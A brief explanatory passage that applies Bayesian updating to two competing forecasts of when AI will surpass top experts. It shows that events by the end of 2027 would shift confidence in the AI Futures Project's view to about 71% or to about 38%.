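What happens by the end of 2027 will not be enough on its own to decide between the AI Futures Project's view and Erdil's. The project's chance of AI better than top experts before 2028 can be taken as 50%, and Erdil's as at most 20%. If such AI arrives in time, a reader who trusted both equally should raise the probability that the project's view is right to at least 71%. If it doesn't, that probability should fall only from 50% to about 38%, because the project's members also thought a later date was quite likely.
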